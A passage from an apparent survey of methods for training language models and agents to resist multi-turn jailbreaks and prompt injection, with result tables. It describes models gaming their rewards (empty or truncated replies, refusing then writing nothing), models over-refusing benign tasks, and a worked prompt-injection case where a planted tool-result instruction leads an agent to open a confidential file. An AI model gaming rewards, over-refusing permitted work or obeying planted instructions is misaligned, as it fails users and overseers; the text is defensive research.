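The reward for declining may also discourage redirection. The instructions ask the model to offer a useful alternative if there is one, but a bare refusal already earns the maximum of 1. If the model explains at turn 5 how a court can pass on documents, the judge might classify the reply as partial compliance with useful information, which earns 0, even though the reply is better than a bare refusal for the user with the debt and no worse for the former partner.

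The researchers found and fixed one way the model gamed its reward. It had drifted towards short, empty answers, which carried little risk of a harm penalty. They now reduce the reward for an acceptable answer by up to 30% if it is much shorter than the reference answer.

The researchers also tried a simpler reward based mainly on harm and removed the sensitive but harmless conversations from this stage. Attack success fell from 20.8% with the full method to 0.8% for X-Teaming, and from 21.7% to 3.3% for Chain-of-Attacks, but the model refused more than a third of one set of harmless prompts. Because the researchers made both changes together, it is unclear which one caused the refusals.

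### TRACE's results

The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B on 120 goals with seven multi-turn attacks, most of which could make several attempts at each goal. These are the average attack success rates:

| Defence | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 74.9% |
| Reminder to consider the whole conversation, no training | 44.0% |
| STAIR | 31.4% |
| TRACE, supervised fine-tuning only | 29.0% |
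| TRACE, both stages | 14.5% |

STAIR, the strongest method compared with TRACE, also reasons before it answers, but it was trained on single requests. It did better than TRACE on one attack, Crescendo, which succeeded 10.0% of the time against STAIR and 14.2% against TRACE. Reinforcement learning halved TRACE's average attack success rate. It had the largest effect on Crescendo, where the rate fell from 40.8% after supervised fine-tuning to 14.2%. The same training method cut the average for Qwen3-8B from 77.0% to 13.8%.

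These are large improvements, but the tests don't show which parts of the assessment matter. The researchers never trained a version without the signs of manipulation or without the two readings. The reinforcement learning stage doesn't reward the plausibility scores, so they could become less accurate without direct penalty.

The undefended model also ran without TRACE's long instructions, so some of the gain may come from asking for an assessment rather than from training the model to make one. The result for the simple reminder suggests that instructions alone can have a large effect.

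The assessment adds an average of 251 tokens per turn in harmless conversations and 521 in attacks, fewer than STAIR's reasoning in both cases. The researchers warn that an attacker who knows the format could try to tamper with the assessment or avoid the 11 listed signs.

### Committing to a decision

Ma and colleagues use a much shorter judgement. The model writes one line on what the user really wants and whether helping could cause harm, one line with the decision to comply or refuse, and then the reply. They argue that the start of the output is a good place for an explicit decision because alignment is shallow.

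A decision in a fixed format also makes a very simple reward possible. The researchers know whether each training conversation grew from a harmful goal or a harmless one, so they can compare the decision with that label:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the decision matches the label and the reply is not empty} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This reward needs no judge and no human labels for individual turns. It works as intended only if every conversation that started from a harmful goal has become harmful by its last turn. If one of these conversations ended with an innocent question instead, the model would still learn to refuse that question.

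Without the condition about empty replies, the model could earn the full reward in every harmful conversation by deciding to refuse and then writing nothing.

Ma and colleagues now limit each turn to 2,048 tokens, which closes another loophole. When they limited only the total length of the conversation, the model learned to write very long replies to the easy early messages until it had no tokens left for the difficult ones. Six replies of 2,048 tokens would still use up the total of 12,288, so preventing this in a seven-turn conversation also depends on the rule about empty replies.

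The reward doesn't depend on what the reply contains, so the model could decide to refuse and then help anyway. Ma and colleagues argue that this doesn't happen in practice. The judges in their tests saw only the reply, so helping after deciding to refuse would have lowered the safety scores. Also, when the model had been forced to decide to refuse, its reply was always safe.

**Why the groups are large.** The model writes 16 outputs for each training conversation, because a group in which every decision is the same has nothing to teach. All the rewards equal the average, so subtracting it leaves zero. If the model refuses with probability $p$, the chance that all $n$ decisions agree is

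$$p^n + (1-p)^n$$

At $p = 0.9$, this is about 66% for a group of four and 19% for a group of 16.

Ma and colleagues also trained models with a reward from a harm classifier that scores the reply itself. This version adds a third decision, safe redirection. The label-only reward leaves that option out because refusing and redirecting can both be right in a harmful conversation, and the label doesn't show which is better.

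### The comparison on the same data

The researchers used their own method and six others to train models on the same conversations, then measured how often each model replied safely on five multi-turn test sets.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: average safe rate | Qwen3-8B: average safe rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.9% | 46.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 75.9% | 59.9% |
| DPO | 69.4% | 80.2% |
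| SDGO (reinforcement learning on the model's own harm verdicts) | 60.6% | 47.9% |
| MTSA | 69.2% | 84.8% |
| MUSE-D | 67.2% | 85.7% |
| X-Boundary | 86.3% | 64.6% |
| Assess, decide, respond: instructions only | 66.3% | 71.8% |
| Assess, decide, respond: label-only reward | 90.4% | 93.4% |
| Assess, decide, respond: judge's reward | 92.9% | 87.6% |

The label-only reward outperforms every other method tested on both models. The choice of test conversations adds only about one percentage point of uncertainty to each average, although that doesn't include differences between training runs. Both rewards made the models refuse more harmless requests.

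On Qwen3-8B, the instructions alone raised the safe rate by about 26 points, and training added about 22 more. On Llama-3.1-8B, the instructions added only 6 points and training added 24. These results suggest that the value of asking for a judgement varies a lot between models. The TRACE tests did not include this instructions-only control.

It also complicates the comparison with the other methods. Ma and colleagues attribute the differences in the table to the training objective, since the data was the same. But they describe no written judgement for the other methods, so the format differs too. On Qwen3-8B, the untrained model with the instructions was safer than the model trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. A fairer test of the reward would give every method the same two lines.

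The researchers also had to adjust the competing methods for Qwen3-8B, because DPO, MTSA, MUSE-D and X-Boundary barely changed the model with their usual settings. The adjustments made the comparison fairer, but the competing methods might do better still with further tuning.

It is unclear which of the two rewards developers should prefer. The Llama model was safer when trained with the judge's reward, but the Qwen model was safer when trained with the label-only reward. Ma and colleagues say their experiments don't explain the difference.

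**What happens without each part.** The researchers removed one element at a time on Llama-3.1-8B:

- Without the decision line, safety fell on every test set. Against attacks written by people, the trained model did worse than the original.
- Without the line about intent, safety fell much less, but the model refused more harmless requests.
- When training adjusted only the tokens up to the decision, the model became more robust and refused somewhat more harmless requests. The quality of its answers didn't change.
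- When the researchers spread the final reward over all the turns, the model became less safe and refused the fewest harmless requests.

The results without the decision line are the most informative. That model still wrote about the user's intent and trained on the same conversations with the judge's reward, but this helped little when it didn't have to commit to an action. The line about intent seems mainly to help the model refuse the right requests. If TRACE works the same way, its stated action may protect the model more than the long assessment before it. This is a guess, because nobody has tested it by removing the parts of TRACE one by one.

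### Which turns should earn the reward

Ma and colleagues' model became less safe when they rewarded every turn, but TRACE trains on every turn and works well. These results are compatible because the two rewards measure different things.

In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, the reward comes from the outcome of the conversation. Suppose a six-turn attack ends with a correct refusal and the reward is shared equally among the six replies. The five ordinary helpful answers before the refusal are then rewarded for an outcome they did not contribute to. A successful harmless conversation adds six more helpful answers. With equal numbers of both kinds of conversation, 11 of every 12 rewarded decisions are to comply. If only the last reply is rewarded, decisions to comply and to refuse are rewarded equally often.

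This rough count fits the researchers' observation that the model complied too readily and seldom refused harmless requests. They also give a related explanation, which is that easy early turns would dominate the training signal.

In TRACE, the reward for a turn depends on that turn's label and reply. In the running example, a good answer earns credit at turn 1, where the label is "allow", but the same kind of answer loses credit at turn 5, where the label is "decline".

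Easy turns also have little influence on training. The model's eight outputs all respond to the same history, so if they are equally good, subtracting their average reward leaves nothing to reinforce. If developers instead spread a final reward over the conversation, an easy turn can gain or lose credit because of something that happened four turns later.

Developers should therefore reward early turns only if they can judge those turns separately. Judging them separately takes more work. TRACE needed a strong model to label thousands of turns and people to check a sample, whereas Ma and colleagues needed only to know how each conversation began.

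Rewarding only the last turn can miss harm when the closure turn comes earlier. In the running example, the model would get full marks for refusing at turn 6 even if it had already named the town at turn 5. Ma and colleagues justify their choice by saying that multi-turn attacks culminate in the final turn, which is true of the attacks they trained on. Nobody has yet compared the two kinds of reward on the same conversations, so the size of the disadvantage is unknown.

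### What fixed conversations miss

Guo and colleagues object that fixed histories don't match how people use a model, and Fengpeng Li and colleagues agree. This objection applies to both methods. TRACE trains on stored histories, in which another model often wrote the earlier replies. Ma and colleagues have the model write all its own replies during training, but the user's messages follow a script. If the model refuses at turn 3, the next message may carry on as though it had answered.

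As a result, the model gets little training on determined users, who respond to a refusal by rewording the request, offering a new reason or approaching the goal another way. It is also never trained on a user who notices that one of its answers revealed too much and follows up on it. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't deal with attackers who adapt.

Hu and colleagues address this in SaFeR-Steer, which they built for models that take images as well as text. Training has three stages.

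The researchers expand single questions about images into lists of user messages. Some lists are harmless, some hide a risky purpose, and some are strong attacks that succeeded against a fixed model.

In the second stage, one model rewrites each planned message to fit the conversation so far, and a stronger model writes careful replies. The researchers keep a conversation only if its least safe reply passes a safety threshold and its replies are helpful enough on average. The student model then learns to imitate the replies in 12,934 of these conversations.

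Hu and colleagues then train the student with reinforcement learning, using a model they call the safety tutor. The tutor scores each of the student's replies for safety, usefulness and faithfulness to the image and the conversation. It also writes the next user message in response, and can change its approach if the student refuses.

**Combining the turns.** The tutor's scores become a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1 for each turn. The reward for the conversation mixes the worst turn with the average:

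$$R = \lambda \min_t r_t + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

If five replies in a six-turn conversation score 0.9 and one scores 0.1, the average is about 0.77, slightly better than a conversation in which every reply scores 0.75. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the first conversation scores only 0.43 while the second still scores 0.75, so several good replies no longer make up for a harmful one.

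Every reply in a conversation then receives the same credit, so the bad reply lowers the credit for the five good ones. This resembles the spread-out reward that went wrong for Ma and colleagues, but each turn's score now contributes to the total, so a poor early answer lowers the reward directly. The credit is still imprecise because the student has five different conversations from each starting point, and the tutor may happen to write harder attacks in some of them. Those conversations will score lower even if the student handled them equally well.

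Hu and colleagues count a conversation as safe if its replies average at least 2.8 on a scale from −3 to 3. This standard is strict and depends partly on tone, since a bare refusal scores 0 and a correct refusal that includes a lecture scores 2.

| Model | Original | Imitation only | All stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 12.6% | 41.6% | 55.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 24.7% | 50.3% | 64.9% |

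Helpfulness rose as well, from 27.1% to 70.3% for the smaller model and from 46.5% to 72.4% for the larger one.

The reactive attacker accounts for only a small part of this. Without it, the smaller model scored 4.5 points lower on safety and 6.3 points lower on helpfulness. Leaving the worst turn out of the reward lowered the scores by about the same amount. Skipping the imitation stage lowered safety by 31 points, so the student evidently needs a reasonable defence before it can learn much from a reactive attacker. However, the test conversations were prepared in advance, so they may understate how much training with this attacker helps against attackers who adapt.

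Testing only the final turn would have missed most of the failures that remained after training. The smaller model failed at the final turn in only 2.6% of conversations, down from 55.7%, but 32.2% of conversations still contained an unsafe reply somewhere, down from 82.1%.

The benefit also shrinks in longer conversations. On SafeMT, an independent test set, training cut the smaller model's attack success rate by about three quarters in two-turn conversations (from 25.6% to 6.2%), but by less than two fifths in eight-turn conversations (from 33.5% to 20.8%).

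### Weighting the uncertain turns

*Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's own inconsistency to determine which turns matter most. Its method, TAD-Align, also trains models that take images. The researchers build the 11,270 training conversations with an automated attacker that adapts its messages, but the conversations stay fixed during reinforcement learning.

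The model produces eight versions of its replies. If some versions of a turn are safe and others aren't, the model is presumably unsure where the boundary lies, so that turn should count for more. The method measures this with

$$U_t = \mathrm{Var}_t \cdot e^{-\bar r_t}$$

where $\bar r_t$ is the average safety score at turn $t$ and $\mathrm{Var}_t$ is the variance of the scores. The weight of each turn is its share of $e^{U_t}$ over the whole conversation.

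The weight for a turn is the variance multiplied by an exponential term. When the model always gives the harmful answer, the variance is zero, so the turn gets zero weight, the same as a turn where the model never gives that answer. The exponential term therefore can't account for turns where the model is consistently unsafe, although Zhu and colleagues say it does.

The weighting can also be very mild. Suppose safety scores run from 0 to 1 and a conversation has three turns that are always safe and one that is safe half the time. The uncertain turn gets a weight of about 0.28 and the others get 0.24 each. The weights would differ more on some other scales.

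On eight-turn SafeMT conversations, the method reduced the attack success rate against Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 48.9% to 28.1%. The researchers compared the training stages but did not compare training with and without turn weighting, so how much the weighting contributed is unknown.

Their most useful finding was that reinforcement learning worked better when they first taught the model to refuse, using about 500 examples. Reinforcement learning alone brought only modest gains, because the model tended to answer even when it had recognised the harmful purpose. As in the experiment where Ma and colleagues removed the decision line, a model that could describe the user's intent still needed to learn to act on it.

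### An attacker that learns

The tutor in SaFeR-Steer reacts to the student within a conversation but doesn't improve during training. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) trains the attacker too. It alternates between training the defender with the attacker frozen and training the attacker with the defender frozen. The two are separate models because a single model playing both roles would receive opposing training signals.

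The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's reward, plus a small term for using the right format. Half of the starting requests are harmless, and the attacker is rewarded when the defender refuses them. The attacker therefore learns both to disguise harmful requests and to make harmless ones look suspicious, which gives the defender practice in refusing the former and answering the latter.

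Wen and colleagues prove that at the ideal end point of this game, the defender replies safely to every possible prompt. The proof assumes that the defender always has a safe reply and always gives its best reply, and safety follows almost directly from those assumptions. The proof doesn't show that alternating training reaches that point, and they describe their procedure as an approximation.

For conversations, the more important limit is that the attacker rewrites each request in isolation during training. The defender is trained on increasingly inventive disguises, but never on a conversation in which its own earlier answers contribute to the harm.

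## Training agents to stop partway through a task

An agent receives a job instead of a question and works through it by calling tools. Before its $t$-th action, its trajectory is

$$h_t = (u, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

where $u$ is the user's instruction, each $a$ is an action such as running a command or sending an email, and each $o$ is what the tool returned.

An agent usually does harm through an action partway through a task. As Yin, Li and Wang (2026) point out in *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment*, an agent can finish with a harmless-looking message after it has already leaked private data or followed an attacker's instruction. A chat model that notices its mistake halfway through a reply can still withhold the rest, but an agent can't take back an email it has sent. The agent therefore has to stop before the action that does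 the harm, which is its equivalent of the closure turn.

Tool results also become part of the input for the next step, and the user may not have written them. A web page or an email can contain instructions meant for the agent, an attack called *prompt injection*. Tool results can also contain facts the agent needs to decide well, such as a note that the files it is about to delete belong to somebody else. The agent therefore can't always decide whether to help when it first reads the user's request.

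### Why refusal in chat may not carry over

The standard test of harmful agent tasks is AgentHarm, which Andriushchenko and colleagues published in 2024. It has 110 harmful tasks, or 440 with variants, in 11 categories such as fraud and harassment. Each harmful task has a benign counterpart of similar difficulty. Scoring depends mostly on written rules that check, for example, whether the agent made particular tool calls with the right details.

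*AgentAlign* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compared refusals on AgentHarm with refusals on AdvBench, an older set of harmful chat requests. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini refused roughly 90% or more of the chat requests but only 9% and 18% of the agent tasks, respectively. Tool use may not explain the whole drop, because the two benchmarks contain different requests and AdvBench is so familiar that developers may have trained on similar ones.

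In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven open models 296 harmful requests, each with a web address, and a tool that could fetch the page. In 33.6% of the cases where a model called the tool, it also wrote a refusal in the same turn. This matters little when the tool only reads a page, but if the tool sent money, the written refusal would not stop the payment.

They then trained each model on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 ordinary exchanges, none involving a tool. In three models, tool calls for harmful requests fell by 20 to 62 percentage points, while the models still used the tool for at least 95% of benign requests. The other four runs failed, including two in which the model stopped calling the tool for benign requests and one in which it produced repeated fragments of tool calls. This was a pilot with one recipe and one run per model,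 so better settings might have prevented some of the failures. The results show that training a model to refuse in words can reduce harmful tool calls, but developers can't rely on this training alone to do so.

Counting only tool calls would also be misleading. Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of the harmful requests, but it gave a harmful answer without the page in 64.5% of the remaining cases.

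### MOSAIC: plan, check, then act or refuse

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) makes the decision to stop an explicit part of the agent's work. In the paper's method, MOSAIC, the agent writes a plan at each step. It can then write a safety check, which considers things such as harmful intent, private data, changes to permissions and whether the action can be undone. It then calls an ordinary tool, gives its final answer, or calls a refusal tool that ends the task and records a reason.

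When refusal is a tool call, the agent chooses between it and other actions, such as sending an email. Training can then make one call more likely and the other less likely. The refusal call also ends the task, so the agent can't keep working after it refuses.

The safety check is optional, and the trained models used it at very different rates. Qwen2.5-7B wrote one on 72% of its turns and Phi-4 on about 31%. Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote one on only 0.1%, because its safety reasoning was part of its ordinary thinking.

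**The reward.** The training tasks come from Agent-SafetyBench, a collection of about 2,000 tasks in 349 simulated environments. Some are harmful, some are benign, and some can be done either safely or unsafely. The model attempts each task four times. A judge, GPT-4o, then compares every pair of attempts, including the plans, checks and tool calls, and picks the safer and more appropriate one. The winner gets 1 point and the loser 0, or each gets 0.5 for a tie. An attempt's total over its three comparisons is $r_{\text{align}}$, and the full reward is

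$$R = r_{\text{align}} + r_{\text{format}} - p_{\text{length}}$$

where $r_{\text{format}}$ is worth up to 2 for well-formed output and $p_{\text{length}}$ penalises turns longer than 400 tokens. Training then makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely. It leaves out the text that tools returned, since the model did not write it.

A judge that compares attempts can separate two acceptable ones when one is better. If the judge instead labeled each attempt as appropriate or inappropriate, the model would learn nothing when all four got the same label.

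**A worked example.** Suppose a user asks which of a shop's recent promotions worked best. The first tool result contains the sales figures and a planted instruction to open a supplier's confidential file. (Agarwal and colleagues illustrate prompt injection with a similar task.)

| Step | Attempt A | Attempt B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetches the sales figures | Fetches the sales figures |
| 2 | Ignores the planted instruction | Opens the confidential file |
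| 3 | Answers that the spring promotion worked best | Gives the same answer |

A judge that reads everything prefers A. A judge that reads only the final answers has to declare a tie, because they are identical.

The tie would do real damage in training. Suppose attempt C does the same as A, and attempt D refuses the whole task. Suppose also that the judge of whole trajectories prefers D's needless refusal to B's breach of confidentiality, and that format and length are equal. The scores are then:

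| Attempt | Whole trajectory: score | Difference from average | Final answer only: score | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | +1.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| B | 0 | −1.5 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| C | 2.5 | +1.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| D | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0 | −1.5 |

If the judge were given only the final answers, training would make B's behaviour more likely. When the judge is given whole trajectories, B loses credit, even for its harmless first step, because every step in an attempt shares one reward. But A and C gained credit for the same first step, so training mainly makes B's second step less likely.

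Real comparisons are noisier than this. In one example from training, a user made a benign request to summarise research on sound therapy. The agent that refused scored 2 out of 3 and beat two agents that gave general answers, even though the judge is instructed to favour helping in borderline cases. In one training run, the judge also preferred whichever attempt it saw first in about 60% of comparisons. Agarwal and colleagues randomise the order so that this bias doesn't systematically favour any one attempt, but it still adds noise to the reward.

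### What MOSAIC changed in four open models

The harm score in the next table runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of AgentHarm's harmful tasks the agent carried out. The injection and completion figures come from Agent Security Bench, a separate test. A direct injection is in the user's message, and an indirect one is in a tool result or elsewhere in the environment. Each cell gives the figures before and after training.

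| Model | Harm score | Harmful tasks refused | Benign tasks refused | Direct injections that succeeded | Indirect injections that succeeded | Benign tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.18 → 0.09 | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% | 55% → 42% | 40% → 33% | 90% → 84% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.09 → 0.08 | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% | 46% → 29% | 46% → 43% | 44% → 85% |
| Phi-4 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% | 19% → 28% | 28% → 39% | 78% → 91% |
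| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 0.02 → 0.03 | 98% → 98% | 34% → 39% | 31% → 26% | 30% → 18% | 84% → 79% |

The training did not make every model more cautious. Before training, Phi-4 refused 43% of benign tasks; afterward, it was much more useful but easier to attack. Qwen3-4B mainly improved at finishing ordinary work, probably because its turns shrank to about a quarter of their former length.

Most of these results come from one training run per model, and results vary a lot between runs. Agarwal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B six more times with the same settings. In three of those runs, the model refused 75% to 77% of harmful tasks, hardly more than the 74% it refused before training. Its refusal rate on benign tasks ranged from 8% to 31%. The average still improved, but a developer who trained the model once could easily see no benefit on harmful tasks.

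The researchers also tested whether agents revealed private information while using tools, which the training had not covered. Qwen2.5-7B's leakage rate fell from 32% to 26% overall, and from 48% to 37% among helpful responses. Phi-4's overall rate fell from 38% to 32%, but its rate among helpful responses barely changed, from 42% to 41%, so most of its apparent gain in privacy came with a drop in helpfulness.

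**The safety check and the refusal tool.** When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with the refusal tool but without the separate safety check, it refused only 59% of harmful tasks, well below all seven runs with the check. The refusal tool was not enough on its own, whereas in Ma and colleagues' experiments on conversations, the explicit decision mattered more than the line about intent before it. However, indirect injections succeeded less often against the model trained without the check (24% against 33%).

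Instructions and a refusal tool can achieve much of this without training. As plain tool-using agents, GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused none of the harmful AgentHarm tasks. With MOSAIC's instructions and refusal tool, they refused 92% and 91% respectively, but they also refused 19% and 24% of the benign tasks. The initial 0% refusal rates probably understate the models' caution. Before the change, GPT-5 had a harm score of only 0.11, compared with 0.68 on benign tasks, so it may have avoided completing harmful tasks in ways that weren't counted as refusals.

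### Teaching agents when to refuse, ask or continue

AgentAlign uses supervised fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues wrote 240 abstract chains of actions, such as a web search followed by file management and an email, and had a model turn them into both harmful and benign instructions for simulated tools. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote refusals for the harmful instructions, and Mistral Large carried out the benign ones step by step. Harmless conversations need to be matched to harmful ones, and using the same chains for both kinds of instruction is one form of this matching. It makes the sequence of tools a poor clue to whether an instruction is harmful.

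On AgentHarm, refusals of harmful tasks rose from 0% to 79.5% for Ministral-8B, from 21.6% to 85.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 52.8% to 88.6% for Functionary-Small. Refusals of benign tasks also rose, from 0% to 2.8% for Ministral-8B, from 0% to 5.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 0.6% to 12.5% for Functionary-Small.

For Qwen2.5-7B, these final rates are as good as MOSAIC's, although the prompts and judges differ. The untrained model refused far more in the MOSAIC tests, probably because it already had the safety instructions and the refusal tool. Imitating refusals may therefore be enough for openly harmful tasks. *RUBAS* (2026) warns that imitation can teach an agent to copy safe behaviour without learning the principle behind it, so that the agent becomes less safe in unfamiliar settings.

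In *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025) train an agent to carry out benign requests, refuse malicious ones and ask for confirmation before sensitive actions, such as deleting a directory. The agent should also ask when the instruction to take a sensitive action comes from a tool result. During training, a simulated user answers yes or no at random, and the agent earns the reward for a sensitive action only if it asks and then obeys the answer.

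After training, a 14B model's score against malicious requests rose from 5.6 to 99.2 on the researchers' own tests, and its score against malicious tools rose from 0 to 94.6. But its accuracy on a standard test of tool use fell from 95.5% to 67.3%. The 7B version's accuracy fell much less, from 95.3% to 91.3%. Sha and colleagues say that the aligned models stay about as useful as the originals. That claim fits their own utility test, where the score rose from 75.0 to 94.6, but not the 14B model's drop on the standard test.

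Asking the user to confirm is a good defence against accidents and planted instructions, because the user doesn't want the harm. It offers little protection against a user who intends the harm, since that user will say yes.

**Repairing failures.** Yin and colleagues have the agent learn from its own failed trajectories. Their method, FATE, runs the current model on a set of tasks and collects the attempts an automatic checker marks as failures. FATE then gives the model the task, the failed attempt and the checker's feedback, and has it propose several corrected versions. Where possible, the checker runs each one from the same starting state and scores it for security, usefulness, avoidance of over-refusal and valid use of tools.

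If these scores were added together, a refusal could rank highest on security alone. FATE therefore discards any repair that falls below a threshold on usefulness, over-refusal or validity. It then drops any repair if another scores at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. The model trains on the best remaining repairs, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, and the process repeats with the improved model.

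After two rounds, five models complied with 13–17% of harmful AgentHarm tasks, down from 63–72%. On AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection, attack success fell from 70–81% to 47–54%, but about half the injections still worked. The models also finished more than twice as many of the user's tasks while under attack. The training input includes the failed attempt and the feedback, which the agent doesn't have when it starts a new task, so the gains depend on skill at repair carrying over to the first attempt.

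*RUBAS* also scores whole trajectories by several standards: the choice of tools, the details passed to them, and the safety and helpfulness of the response. Scoring the details separately makes sense because the same email tool can send a file to a colleague or to a stranger. A single pass or fail would not identify which part of the model's behaviour to change.

**Continuing past a hazard.** Refusal is often the wrong response to a danger on the screen. If a pop-up tries to trick an agent that is editing a spreadsheet, the agent should ignore the pop-up and finish the spreadsheet. Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, built training tasks for this by adding hazards to ordinary computer tasks without changing the user's goal. They score a trajectory by

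$$r(\tau) = r_c(\tau)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\big[(s_t,a_t)\notin\mathcal H\big]$$

where $r_c$ measures how well the agent completed the task, $s_t$ is the state of the computer and $\mathcal H$ is the set of forbidden events. One forbidden action makes the whole product zero, even if the agent later restores the screen to how it was.

The full training set has 2,199 demonstrations of ordinary tasks, 460 of working safely around a hazard and 81 of refusing. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on different mixtures of these demonstrations for the same number of training steps. They tested how well it did ordinary desktop tasks on OSWorld, and how safely it acted on OS-BLIND, where the instructions are benign but the context makes them dangerous to follow.

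| Training data | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks avoided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary tasks only | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and hazards | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and extra refusals | 43.2% | 66.7% |
| All three kinds | 49.7% | 66.3% |

Only 81 refusals, 3% of the full set, produced most of the improvement in avoiding attacks. But the safety measure counts an attack as avoided whenever the harm doesn't happen, so an agent that refused the task or got stuck would score as well as one that finished it safely. The refusals may have taught the agent to recognise danger, or just to give up more readily in suspicious surroundings, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can't separate these. The hazard demonstrations seem to help the agent stay useful, since replacing them with more refusals lowered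 its score on ordinary tasks by 6.5 points. Further reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks alone raised completion to 54.2% and lowered avoidance only slightly, to 64.3%.

### When permission becomes clear during the task

An agent that stops too readily may look safe in tests like these. *AGENTBOUNDARY* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such agents from safe ones by using four versions of each task, all with the same tools and workflow. One is plainly harmful, one looks routine but requires an unauthorised action, one is plainly benign, and one looks risky but is fully authorised. The facts that determine whether an action is allowed may appear only as the agent works.

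They tested 17 combinations of models and agent programs on 1,000 of these sets. GPT-5.5 stayed safe on 99.5% of the routine-looking unauthorised tasks but completed only 28.7% of the risky-looking authorised ones. The corresponding figures were 99.9% and 40.4% for Claude Opus 4.8, and 99.5% and 58.7% for Kimi K3. These agents evidently respond to how risky a task looks as well as to whether they have permission.

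The researchers trained a separate model, based on Qwen3-14B, to rewrite the agent's reasoning just before each action, without retraining the agent itself. They trained this model on examples of leaving sound reasoning alone, redirecting reasoning that leads towards a forbidden action, and correcting unnecessary refusals. The agent then chooses its action again using the rewritten reasoning.

Across ten combinations, this raised completion of the risky-looking authorised tasks by 18.2 points on average and safety on the unauthorised ones by 5.4 points. With GPT-5.5, an untrained version of the rewriter raised completion to 46.7% but cut safety on the unauthorised tasks to 87.6%. Training the rewriter raised these figures to 57.8% and 99.5%. But GPT-5.5's safety across all four versions of the tasks fell from 99.4% to 95.5%.

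Correcting the agent at each step suits harm that emerges late, because the rewriter has the tool results so far. However, it requires running another model and does not change the agent's own judgement.

### Harm spread over harmless instructions

In most of this work, the agent should stop at the very beginning. AgentHarm's tasks state their harmful purpose in the instruction, and AgentAlign's refusals respond to that instruction before the agent acts. MOSAIC can stop at any step, but its judge is instructed to prefer immediate refusal of harmful tasks, to treat a task as harmful only when it is clearly and explicitly unsafe, and otherwise to lean towards helping. Prompt injection does require a decision partway through, but the agent has to notice one foreign instruction rather than a pattern in what the user wants.

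Intent can also accumulate over a series of instructions that are each ordinary. Suppose the user who is looking for a former partner asks an agent to collect some public posts, then to list the places they mention, and later to book a train to one of them. The agent may carry out each instruction correctly. A judge that followed MOSAIC's instructions and considered only the booking would probably mark the agent down for refusing it.

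None of the training results above comes from tasks of this kind. AgentBoundary's disguised tasks are the closest, but each is a single request that conceals a forbidden action, and the training there changes a separate model. Feng and colleagues' AgentHazard, in which legitimate-looking steps lead to harm, is a test, not a training method. Agarwal and colleagues cite 2025 work by Li, He and colleagues on innocent tool calls that become dangerous in sequence, but they don't test MOSAIC on it. Their results therefore can't show that an agent has learned to connect one instruction with another.

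Developers could adapt the methods by having a judge compare trajectories that run over several instructions, and by including matched benign sequences that use the same tools for an innocent purpose. They would also have to label the first action that completes the harm, because an agent can stop too late, for example by booking the train and then refusing to print the ticket.

### How released models do

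Anthropic (2026) reports how often its recent models refuse harmful agent tasks without the extra safeguards in its products. The coding test has 61 requests that violate Anthropic's policies, such as writing malware, and the researchers ran each one ten times in Claude Code. The computer-use test has 112 tasks involving surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse.

| Model | Harmful coding requests refused | Harmful computer-use tasks refused |
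|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.6% | 58.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 84.3% | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85.2% | 79.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 88.5% | 87.5% |

Haiku 5.5 also helped with 98.9% of 61 sensitive but permitted security requests, up from 88.7% for Haiku 4.5. On coding, the newer model is therefore better at telling harmful requests from permitted ones, not just more cautious. Anthropic doesn't report how often the models helped with permitted computer-use tasks, so greater caution could explain part of the gain there. The most careful of these models still failed to refuse about one in eight harmful tasks, though accepting a task doesn't always lead to harm.

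Resistance to prompt injection improved much more. The chance of an attacker succeeding within 15 attempts fell from 83.2% for Haiku 4.5 to 7.1% for Haiku 5.5, and it was 1.0% for Opus 5.5. Most of Haiku 5.5's remaining weakness was in operating a computer through its screen, where attackers succeeded 24.4% of the time, compared with 0.2% in coding.

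## Measuring missed harm and wrongful refusal

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test of harmful requests. To judge whether training worked, developers must therefore measure both how much harm the model still allows and how many innocent people it turns away. Conversations make both harder to measure, because a model can fail at any turn and a single refusal can affect everything that follows.

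### Counting missed harm

The most common figure is the attack success rate, which counts a goal as achieved if the attacker gets real help with it at least once. The result therefore depends heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. In a side experiment with an automated attacker that sends single messages, *TRACE* measured the same two models at three different limits:

| Attempts allowed per goal | Untrained Llama-3.1-8B | After TRACE training |
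|---|---|---|
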